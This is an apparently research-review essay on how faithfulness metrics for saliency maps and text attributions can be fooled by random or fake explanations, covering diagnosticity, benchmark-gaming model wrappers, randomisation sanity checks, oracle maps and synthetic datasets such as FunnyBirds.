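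Diagnosticity depends on u being more faithful than v. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε for each pair, the measured value is within ε of the true one. They consider this "highly likely" because the real methods, unlike random numbers, use the model, but they didn't measure ε. If ε were 0.1, the margin of 10 points either way would be as wide as the range of the top five metrics on BERT. The order of the metrics may be more reliable than the values, since every metric was computed on the same pairs.

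A diagnosticity of 77% could come from a flawed metric or from flawed attributions. A perfect metric would score about 77% if 47% of the real attributions were no better than random, because it would rank the real attribution above the random one in only half of those cases.

The choice of real methods may also favour comprehensiveness. Word omission ranks tokens by how much confidence falls when each is removed, so no single token has higher comprehensiveness than its top-ranked one.

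Basu and Chakraborty's results give some reason to doubt the assumption. They tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. For each of 500 texts, they kept only the top 20% of tokens and compared the result with those from 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats.

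The win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In these 14, the gradients often selected function words at the start of a sentence instead of the words that mattered to the task. Three of the 18 were nearly ties, with win rates within 1.5 percentage points of 50%.

This evidence is partly circular, because Basu and Chakraborty judged the attributions with a test much like sufficiency. If that test is flawed, some of the 18 attributions may be better than they seem. The models also differ from the ones Chan and colleagues used. But the results make it unsafe to assume an attribution is better than random just because a real method produced it.

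### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the model can be altered to give almost any attribution a high score. They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was intact, contained only the highlighted tokens, or had those tokens missing. They then built a wrapper around the original model:

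- For an intact text, it returns the original model's output, so the prediction and the explanation stay the same.
- For the highlighted tokens alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted class.
- For a text without those tokens, it returns a confidence of 0 in that class.

For example, a model's confidence might be 0.7 on "I like this movie. The acting is great." and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper changes the 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible value for this text.

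The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews when the top 10% of tokens are removed.

| Attribution | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Random highlights with the wrapper scored far above LIME without it. The paper prints the same random scores for a second dataset, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. On the three other datasets, the wrapper raised the scores of random highlights from 0.04–0.10 to 0.65–0.91. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original model was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted tokens.

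The new scores are accurate in the sense that the wrapped model does lose confidence when words are missing, but this loss is unrelated to how it classifies an intact review. The trick is therefore a bigger problem for leaderboards that compare different models than for comparisons of several attributions on one ordinary model.

Scoring random highlights on the same wrapped model might expose the second network's effect on the scores. If that network reacts to any missing words, random highlights would score about as well as the real ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate network for each attribution method, so their results don't show whether this control would work.

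Hsia and colleagues also produced uninformative explanations that passed EVAL-X, a test meant to catch explanations that merely encode the model's prediction. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator network trained on texts with random words masked. The researchers highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class, according to word counts in the training data. The evaluator classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from those words, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews, which was close enough to pass. Any two models that made the same prediction for a review would get the same explanation.

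### Random scores that keep more words

Fake-CAM does well on average drop because it leaves almost the whole image visible, and soft sufficiency, a metric for text, has the same weakness. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. A higher result is better, so attributions with large scores have an advantage because they keep more of the text.

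In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested random token scores on IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The random scores ranked second of eight, just behind Grad-ELLM, the method the paper introduces.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
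| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores in an attribution to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both models in the main experiment. On soft comprehensiveness, they still ranked sixth of nine for both models, tied in one case, and they came first on SST for one model. Controlling the number of words therefore fixes sufficiency much better than comprehensiveness.

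Ordinary deletion and insertion tests in the same paper show a similar difference. Across two models and three datasets, the random order came last on insertion in five of six cases, but on deletion in only two, including one tie. Noise on images also did better on deletion than on insertion. In text, scattered gaps might break up phrases, doing damage similar to that of false edges in images.

### Ungrammatical leftovers and remembered facts

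Deleting a word, unlike blacking out a pixel, shortens the input and puts the words on either side next to each other. The deletion can also reverse the text's meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". The model's confidence may then drop because the remaining text is ungrammatical or has a different meaning, whether or not the deleted words were important.

Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infill, which replaces the missing tokens with tokens from other texts. Deletion reduces their film example to "gorgeous seductive", while infill might produce "gorgeous a seductive an". The choice had a large effect on some win rates for attention weights:

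| Model and dataset | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

They suggest that deletion does worse on IMDB because it cuts a long review down to a fragment, while infill preserves its length. They also describe infill as closer to the model's training data. Infilled text is closer in length and in its individual words, but it is no more grammatical than text with tokens deleted.

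Fidelity scores for text, like those for images, depend on what replaces the removed input. A special token for unknown words was an especially bad replacement for the language model GPT-2. On 100 SST sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when tokens were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with that special token.

Language models can also fill in missing information from what they learned in training, so even a correct attribution may have low comprehensiveness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) observes this on WikiBio, a set of Wikipedia biographies, where a model can still write a plausible continuation after the relevant sentences are removed. Random sentences scored poorly on this test, as they should.

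The opposite problem arises when almost any removal ruins the output. Basu and Chakraborty also scored individual steps in the reasoning that large models write before answering. In one case, the highlighted steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19% against random steps. Across 120 combinations of model, task and metric, poor win rates often accompanied high raw scores.

A comprehensiveness of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless random steps score much lower. But the 19% win rate may exaggerate the failure, because it counts ties as losses. If removing any set of steps destroys the answer, most comparisons could be ties.

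### Explanations in words

Although random numbers are a fair control for token scores, random words would not make a believable explanation, so *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses explanations that are coherent but wrong for the model in question.

They gave two copies of a language model different false facts. One might be told that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful only to the first copy. Diagnosticity is again the share of pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation a higher score.

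The tests covered seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table covers fact checking and multi-hop questions, which take several facts to answer.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Multi-hop, Qwen | Multi-hop, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens (replace the reasoning with dots) | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Early answering (cut the reasoning short) | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
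| Paraphrasing (reword the reasoning) | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| Adding mistakes (insert an error) | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Simulatability (does the explanation help another model predict the answer?) | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Only paraphrasing scored above 0.50 on all four tasks with both models, but its margin was statistically significant in just five of those eight cases. The values near zero again come mostly from ties. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of early answering, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.752 to 0.030. The multi-hop results are also uncertain, because with only 200 questions, chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57.

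On the same fact-checking task, the filler-token version of the metric scored the right explanation as better in 82% of pairs for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. Ties are unlikely to explain the 28%, since this version measures the exact change in confidence. The metric may respond to how much the missing text disrupts each model, whether or not the explanation is correct.

These tests also depend on the models using the false facts. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each model assigned a higher likelihood to the faithful explanation than to the wrong one. The models nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on an analogy task. One metric scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen on the analogy task, but neither score is strong evidence about the metric if the models didn't reason as intended.

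*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was known from a separate criterion to be more faithful. Their scores differed by a statistically significant amount on every metric tested, but one metric, based on blocking the model's attention to its written reasoning, ranked the less faithful model higher.

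## Noise that passes the randomisation test

Fidelity metrics alter the input and leave the network unchanged. The model randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues instead keeps the input fixed, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and checks whether the saliency map changes. A map that stays the same doesn't reflect what the network learned.

Random noise passes the randomisation test with a nearly perfect score. The test does expose edge filters and centred blobs, because each gives the same map for every network. That is why it seems useful alongside deletion, on which an edge filter can beat real methods.

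### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues randomise the network layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until the whole network is random. In a second version, they randomise a single layer and keep the others. Each time, they compute a new map for the same image and compare it with the original. A low similarity counts as a good result. They measure similarity by rank correlation (with and without the sign of the values), by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and by how well the edge directions in the maps agree.

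(A related test trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct ones.)

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, so they passed the test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, and Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with random weights. The map would therefore be useless for finding out what the trained network had learned.

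The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

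*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict for maps built into a vision transformer. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps with no negative values, because even two independent maps of uniform noise between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

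### Why fresh noise scores so well

Suppose a saliency method draws a new map of random noise each time it runs. Its maps for the trained and randomised networks are then independent, with an expected correlation of zero. On a 224×224 image, the actual correlation would usually be within 0.01 of zero, so the noise gets a nearly ideal score on individual images as well as on average.

In their appendix, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps to find out what a low similarity looks like, so that they could check that high values were meaningful. For uniform noise, the two rank correlations were 0.00016 and −0.0015, and the SSIM was 0.00076. A noise generator would get these scores on their test, which is why noise did well on the randomisation metrics of Stassin and colleagues.

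Noise fails the test only if the same noise is used every time, because the maps being compared are then identical and their similarity is 1. This matters when noise is the reference for a bad score. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, score each method relative to a random map that is meant to violate the property under test as much as possible. For this test the noise has to stay fixed, because fresh noise would give a reference similarity near zero. Their formula, one minus the ratio of the method's similarity to the reference similarity, would then give meaningless values.

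Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove the point for SSIM. For a patch at the same position in two maps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for independent noise. The second fraction is then C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). For uniform noise between 0 and 1, each variance is 1/12, so with the usual C₂ of 0.0009 this fraction is about 0.005.

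Noise also improves the score of a map that ignores the network, such as the output of an edge filter. Adding fresh noise with the same variance as the map lowers the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation from 1 to 0.5, and noise with nine times the map's variance lowers it to 0.1. The map therefore appears more sensitive to the network as the noise increases.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can't be used to separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the map. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically between neighbouring pixels that they resemble noise. They do depend on the weights, so the Gradients method should pass, but their roughness probably explains part of the very low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation.

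Some recent papers still treat lower similarity as a better result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation. Fresh noise would score nearly 1, the maximum, on this measure.

Correlation is undefined for a constant map, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) sets it to zero in that case. A method that always returned a constant map would therefore pass the randomisation test with an ideal score. Fake-CAM would not, because its one black corner pixel makes the correlation defined and equal to 1.

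### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map can score too poorly, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it. A faithful map should then give the lake a value near zero both before and after randomisation.

They show this on VGG-16 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that work much like deep Taylor decomposition. They kept the weights up to layer 12 and randomised the remaining layers five times. The maps still outlined a fish and the fingers holding it, and still ignored grass and water.

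Large activations also tend to remain influential. Consider a neuron in the first randomised layer with two groups of inputs, where every activation in the "large" group is at least K times any activation in the "small" group. The new weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is no more than

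P = 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(size of small group / size of large group)

For groups of equal size, this is 14.8% when K is 2 and only 3.2% when K is 10. The neuron's output may change completely, but the parts of the image that caused the large activations will probably still dominate it. The theorem covers a single neuron, and the evidence that the effect persists through a whole network comes from examples like the fish.

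Networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated clearly with the original ones. A faithful map shouldn't change much then. Adding noise would improve the map's test result but make it less faithful.

None of this explains an unchanged map when every layer is random, as with Guided Backpropagation on the bone X-rays.

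### Rankings that disagree with fidelity metrics

Binder and colleagues began by running a fidelity test and the randomisation test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and got conflicting results. The fidelity test replaced the regions a map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than Gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

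Bommer and colleagues found a similar trade-off with networks that identify the decade from a map of annual temperatures. LRP, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did well on faithfulness and poorly on randomisation. The gradient and methods that average it, such as SmoothGrad, did the opposite. Integrated Gradients did well on faithfulness here but not in Binder and colleagues' results, so the conflict between the tests seems more general than any particular ranking of methods.

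The conflict doesn't establish which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that distribution shift and the choice of fill affect fidelity tests. But those tests are at least run on the trained network that people will use, while the randomisation test uses a network that nobody would deploy. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

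### A smoothed test and a complexity test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to repair the test. The smooth version computes maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and averages them before measuring similarity. Averaging removes much of the pixel-to-pixel noise, so the noise can't improve a method's score as much.

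As expected, gradient-based methods did worse under the smooth test, while Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for a small part of the gap, or averaging 50 maps removes too little of the noise.

The smooth test doesn't reliably catch pure noise either. Two averages of 50 independent noise maps are still independent, so their expected correlation is still zero. SSIM would rise because averaging shrinks the variances relative to C₂, but in the earlier example it would only go from 0.005 to about 0.21, which is still low. The test also needs at least 50 times as many maps, and it may remove noise that a user of the method would see.

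Their efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how complex the map is before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (H_after − H_before) / H_before, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy of the map's values. To compute it, the test sorts the values into 100 bins, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. H is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. A random network gives less certain predictions, so Hedström and colleagues expect the entropy of a faithful map to rise, which gives a positive score.

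This removes the advantage of fresh noise, which is equally disordered before and after randomisation and so has an expected score of 0, the same as an edge filter. Hedström and colleagues compared ten real methods and a random map on four combinations of network and dataset, and the random map consistently ranked lower on the efficient test than on the original. In some settings, though, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by a small margin, presumably because their maps became slightly less complex after randomisation.

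Entropy does not depend on where the values are in the map. If a map moved from the dog to the lawn but kept the same mix of high and low values, it would score 0, the same as a map that had not changed. The assumption that a random network should have a more complex map is also doubtful. In *Playing the network backward*, the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on which parts of the image were visible, so LIME correctly returned a constant map. A constant map has zero entropy, so LIME would score −1, the worst possible score.

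Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the three tests by checking whether their results held steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, each of the two revised tests scored higher than the original in 12. At least one of them beat the original in every combination, but sometimes by as little as 0.001. The highest score was 0.74, and a perfect test would score 1.

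Saliency maps from all methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed more when randomisation started from the layer nearest the input than when it started from the layer nearest the output, and the differences between methods shrank. In either order, the networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first layer was randomised, so a drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the spatial pattern inside the network is gone.

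### Combining the test with deletion

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. If a method's map stays the same when the whole network is randomised, that is strong evidence against the method. A partial failure is weaker evidence, because the lower layers or the similarity measure may be responsible. In *Playing the network backward*, for example, LIME's maps largely kept their edge directions after randomisation, with a correlation of about 0.86 on two networks, but their rank correlation was low. LIME scores patches whose outlines come from the image, so the outlines stay when the scores change.

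Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a saliency method, since freshly drawn noise also passes. Adding a deletion test excludes some uninformative maps, but not all.

| Uninformative map | Similarity after randomisation | Deletion | Can it pass both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | About 0 | Can beat real methods with a black fill | Yes |
| The same noise every time | 1 | Same as fresh noise | No |
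| Edge filter | 1 | Can beat some real methods | No |
| Centred blob | 1 | Can do well if the subject is central | No |
| Fake-CAM | 1 | Usually poor, but depends on how the software breaks ties | No |
| Heatmap in a new random position each time | Usually low | May do well if solid holes do more damage than scattered ones | Possibly |

Only uninformative maps that change on every run can pass both the randomisation test and a fidelity test. An edge filter may also pass if enough fresh noise is added to it each time. The two tests together are therefore worst at detecting noise, the control that has most often outscored real methods on deletion.

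Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use both kinds of test. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. On four image classifiers, its insertion score exceeded its deletion score by 0.494 on average, the largest gap among the nine methods compared. The average rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was 0.051. Møller and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps depend on how the classifier works rather than on a shortcut such as outlining the object.

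The results don't include a random map, which would also have had a correlation near zero. Its insertion–deletion gap might not have been zero, because the two tests used different fills. Nieradzik and colleagues found a gap of 0.226 for noise when insertion started from a blurred image and deletion replaced pixels with black. The datasets differ, but Ra-NEM's gap is large enough that its maps are unlikely to be just noise.

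It is harder to rule out the shortcut, in which Ra-NEM's second network learns only to outline objects. That network takes the classifier's internal activations as input. If the test randomises the classifier's weights but leaves the second network unchanged, the network receives scrambled input, so its maps will change even if it has learned the shortcut.

A quick way to detect noise that is redrawn on each run is to compute the map twice on the same trained network. A real method should give nearly the same map both times, while two noise maps will be unrelated. This check would miss a noise generator that used the network's weights as its random seed. Its map would be identical on every run, change completely when the weights changed, and still score as well as any other noise on deletion.

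## What a high-scoring baseline proves, and how to validate a metric

If noise scores as well as Grad-CAM, the metric may be unable to distinguish them, or Grad-CAM's maps may be no better than chance for that model. The two scores alone can't settle which explanation is right. On the silicon wafers, Jia and colleagues had good reason to blame the Grad-CAM maps, because another method did far better than random on the same test. But a high-scoring method is an imperfect reference point, since its score may result from a flaw in the metric.

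### A flawed metric or an uninformative map

An oracle map is a better reference because the experimenter planted the features the model relies on and so knows the map is correct. These invented deletion scores, where lower is better, show how an oracle map separates the two explanations.

| Oracle | Random | Method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The metric works, and the method's maps are no better than chance |
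| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The metric hardly distinguishes a correct map from noise |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | The metric works, and the maps are informative |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | The metric prefers noise to the truth |

When the oracle scores 0.49, the method would score about 0.50 whether it was excellent or useless, so finding a flaw in the metric doesn't show that the maps were good.

A tie can also come from testing too few images. Suppose a method's real advantage over random is 0.02 on average, and the per-image difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference is about ±0.028, so it will often include zero. Detecting the advantage four times out of five takes about 200 images.

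The oracle also gives the best possible score. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that this score depends on how many pixels matter. If a model's output depends equally on 10 of 100 pixels, the best deletion curve falls in a straight line over ten removals and then stays at zero. The area under this curve is 0.05, and the best insertion score is 0.95.

In one of the artificial settings in *AttributionLab*, Integrated Gradients and two other methods reached the best possible scores. The metrics' rankings of the methods also closely matched a ranking based on the known ground truth. Deletion can therefore work well under controlled conditions, and its failures on photographs probably come more from how a trained network reacts to the altered images than from deletion itself.

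### Choosing the right oracle

Using the removal order with the lowest deletion score as the oracle assumes that the metric is correct. In the version of the four-patch example where the score falls to 0 once the blanked area splits, a search for the lowest deletion score would return an order such as A, D, C, B, which scores 0.275, instead of the true order, which scores 0.375.

An annotator's box around the object isn't an oracle either, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note, because the classifier may use the surroundings.

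The correct map can also depend on the fill value, as in the linear model of Picard and colleagues, so an oracle for one fill may be wrong for another. One way to avoid this is to plant a feature whose location determines which pixels matter, such as a shape on an irrelevant background. The background should then rank last with any reasonable fill.

Evidence that appears twice causes another problem. Suppose a model outputs 1 if patch A or patch B is visible, and 0 if both are missing.

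| Order | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Both orders get the best possible insertion score, because A alone is enough for the model. But the order A, C, D, B gets the worst possible deletion score, because B stays in the picture until the end. This is an example of the conflict between criteria that Shanklin and colleagues described. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the map should show evidence that is enough by itself or all the evidence the model could fall back on.

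### Would anyone submit a fake map?

A defender of these metrics could reply that nobody would publish Fake-CAM or random noise as a saliency method. A metric might score these maps too highly and still rank serious methods in the right order.

This defence works only if the flaw doesn't affect real methods. Fake-CAM scores well because it hides almost nothing, and real CAMs also differ in how much they hide. Noise benefits from scattering the removed pixels, and so do gradient maps. The fake maps have extreme values of properties that vary among real methods, so the same flaws can change how those methods rank.

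Some researchers now also design saliency methods around the metrics. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method directly on deletion and insertion. Training changes the maps in whatever way improves the score, whether by finding the right pixels or by exploiting a flaw in the metric, even if nobody intends to cheat. In the four-patch example with the splitting rule, training could turn a correct map into one that ranks the patches A, D, C, B.

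*Learn to Rank* averages its test scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which makes it harder for a method to score well because of a weakness in one fill. But the average doesn't show whether the results differ between fills. For example, a method that beats random by 0.10 with two fills and loses to it by 0.05 with the third has an average advantage of 0.05.

*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single map is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics, including deletion and insertion. The theorem assumes that such a map exists and uses one fixed measure of how much each removal affects the model. Even if the metrics share a best map, they can still rank two imperfect maps in opposite orders, and researchers mostly compare imperfect maps.

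### Why ranking noise last isn't enough

A metric that ranks uninformative maps above informative ones is usually flawed. There are exceptions, because a centred blob may be nearly right on many photographs and a real method may be worse than chance.

Ranking noise last isn't enough to validate a metric, because the metric can still be poor at comparing real maps. For example, a metric could check only whether a map ranks patch A first. A random map passes a quarter of the time and a correct map always passes, so the metric separates them well. But it also gives a perfect score to the order A, D, C, B, which has a deletion score of 0.475 in the original four-patch example, close to the chance level of 0.50.

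A metric could rank noise last without running the model, for example by measuring how much of the map falls on the main object in the photograph. The same metric could also score well on diagnosticity, the share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly, if the worse map in each pair is always random.

Copies of the oracle shifted by 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels make a harder test, because the score should get steadily worse even though the shape stays the same.

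### Shapes on unrelated backgrounds

To get correct maps for realistic networks, Domeniconi and colleagues created a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty. They placed the shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with random colours, angles, sizes and positions. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds that were not in the training set, so the background could not help a network identify the shape. Their four networks reached about 99% accuracy.

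They applied ten saliency methods, five of them CAMs, and measured each map's cosine similarity to the correct map, which marks the shape. They then checked how strongly each metric's scores correlated with this similarity. ARCC, their own metric, had the highest correlation and average drop had the lowest.

In a repeat of the comparison on an existing dataset of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal and average drop was again last. None of the ten methods was a fake, which makes these results the best evidence against the defence that only fake maps expose average drop's flaw.

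The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker. Cosine similarity penalises a map for covering too much. If a map is 1 over an area that contains the whole shape and is four times its size, and 0 elsewhere, its similarity to the truth is only 0.5. ARCC also penalises large maps, while ROAD depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, so using cosine similarity to measure truth may explain part of ARCC's lead.

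The correct maps are also approximate. A network could identify a triangle from one corner, and a map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but have low similarity to the whole triangle. The network has to use the interior to tell a filled circle from an empty one, so a correct map that marks only the outline of an empty circle omits part of the evidence.

### Birds with removable parts

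*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each species has its own combination of versions of these parts, out of 2,592 possible combinations.

The renderer can draw the bird without any chosen part, so removing a part leaves no gap in the image to fill. A bird with a missing part would still be unlike the images an ordinary network is trained on, so Hesse and colleagues included such birds in the training data. Removing a part during the test therefore doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label assigns each of them equal probability.

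To estimate the true importance of a part, they remove it and record how far the class score falls. They compare these falls with the importance that a saliency map gives to each part. With ρ for the average rank correlation between the two,

single deletion = (1 + ρ) / 2

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is not far above chance.

In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them, and the order of the methods changed from one network to another. Grad-CAM and the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues tended to miss important parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

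The estimates of true importance assume each part acts by itself. If a network can recognise a species from either the beak or the tail, removing either one alone hardly changes the class score, so both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and argue that most saliency maps share it, because they give each feature a single number.

### Networks with known rules

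Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks to follow particular rules. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and can contain a letter A or B, a large box and a small box, all white on black. In a simple task, the answer is 1 if the large box is present. In a more complex one, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it is absent.

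The images fall into 12 groups, one for each combination of objects. Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images from every group and compared groups that differ in only one object to confirm that the network followed the rule. Accuracy was nearly always above 95%, but fell to 90% for one group in a complex task.

A map counted as a success if more than half of its total value fell on the relevant objects. On the two simple tasks, most methods succeeded on average, but Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. On the five complex tasks, every method did worse, and in many groups more of the maps' value fell on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. Only one method succeeded in every group of a complex task, and only on one of the five tasks.

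This shows that well-known saliency methods can fail even on very simple images. If a network combines several cues in real photographs, a score close to chance may be accurate for its saliency maps. So when noise scores as well as a saliency method, the metric isn't necessarily at fault.

The 0.5 threshold doesn't separate real methods from every control. On a black background, an edge filter gives nonzero values only to the objects. The outlines of the two boxes are about 40 and 16 pixels long, so when no other objects are present, the filter puts about 70% of its total on the large box. If the large box is the relevant one, the filter passes without using the network.

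What the correct map should show is also debatable when the answer depends on something missing. In the complex task above, the letter matters only because the large box is absent. Kim and colleagues count the letter as the correct region, but a saliency map cannot mark the absent box.

### Cues that nobody planted

For all of these datasets, the experimenter has to show that the network uses the planted feature. High accuracy doesn't prove this, because the network may have learned another way to get the answer. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, warn that even on artificial data the supposed truth may not match the model's reasoning, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would show whether it does.

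Testing the network on pairs of images that differ in one object gives better evidence than accuracy alone. It can rule out the other objects as the cause of a change in the answer, but it can't show which part of an object the network uses.

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, designed a network in which one half of each image is guaranteed to be irrelevant to the prediction, whatever the network learns. The two halves pass through separate branches, one setting the direction of an arrow and the other setting only its length. A fixed final step then discards the length and keeps the direction as the prediction.

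When applied to the raw vector, Grad-CAM put up to 72% of its total value on the irrelevant half. When adapted to explain only the vector's direction, it put at least 99.9% on the relevant half. Because we know which half is relevant, the error must be in the original maps.

A calculation showed that if the two branches shared information in both directions, the supposedly irrelevant half would influence the prediction 10.8 times as much as the other half at the strongest level of mixing. A map that highlighted the supposedly irrelevant half would then be correct, even though the images would look exactly the same. To avoid this, the design lets information flow only from the relevant half to the branch for length.

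This guarantee establishes only that one half of the image is irrelevant. It doesn't provide a correct ranking of the pixels in the other half. The two-branch network is also unlike the classifiers people normally want to explain.

### From artificial images to photographs

A metric that works on artificial images may fail on photographs. Hesse and colleagues say their artificial birds don't reflect every real challenge, and they recommend also testing on natural images. Domeniconi and colleagues note that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes. When Kim and colleagues replaced their black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, the saliency methods did worse.

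Artificial images can also hide the problem the researcher is looking for. If the background and the fill value are both black, deleting background pixels changes nothing. Random deletion then creates no false edges outside the objects, so the deletion test looks better than it would on a lawn or a brick wall. Textured backgrounds, like those in the *Where's Waldo?* images, make the test fairer.

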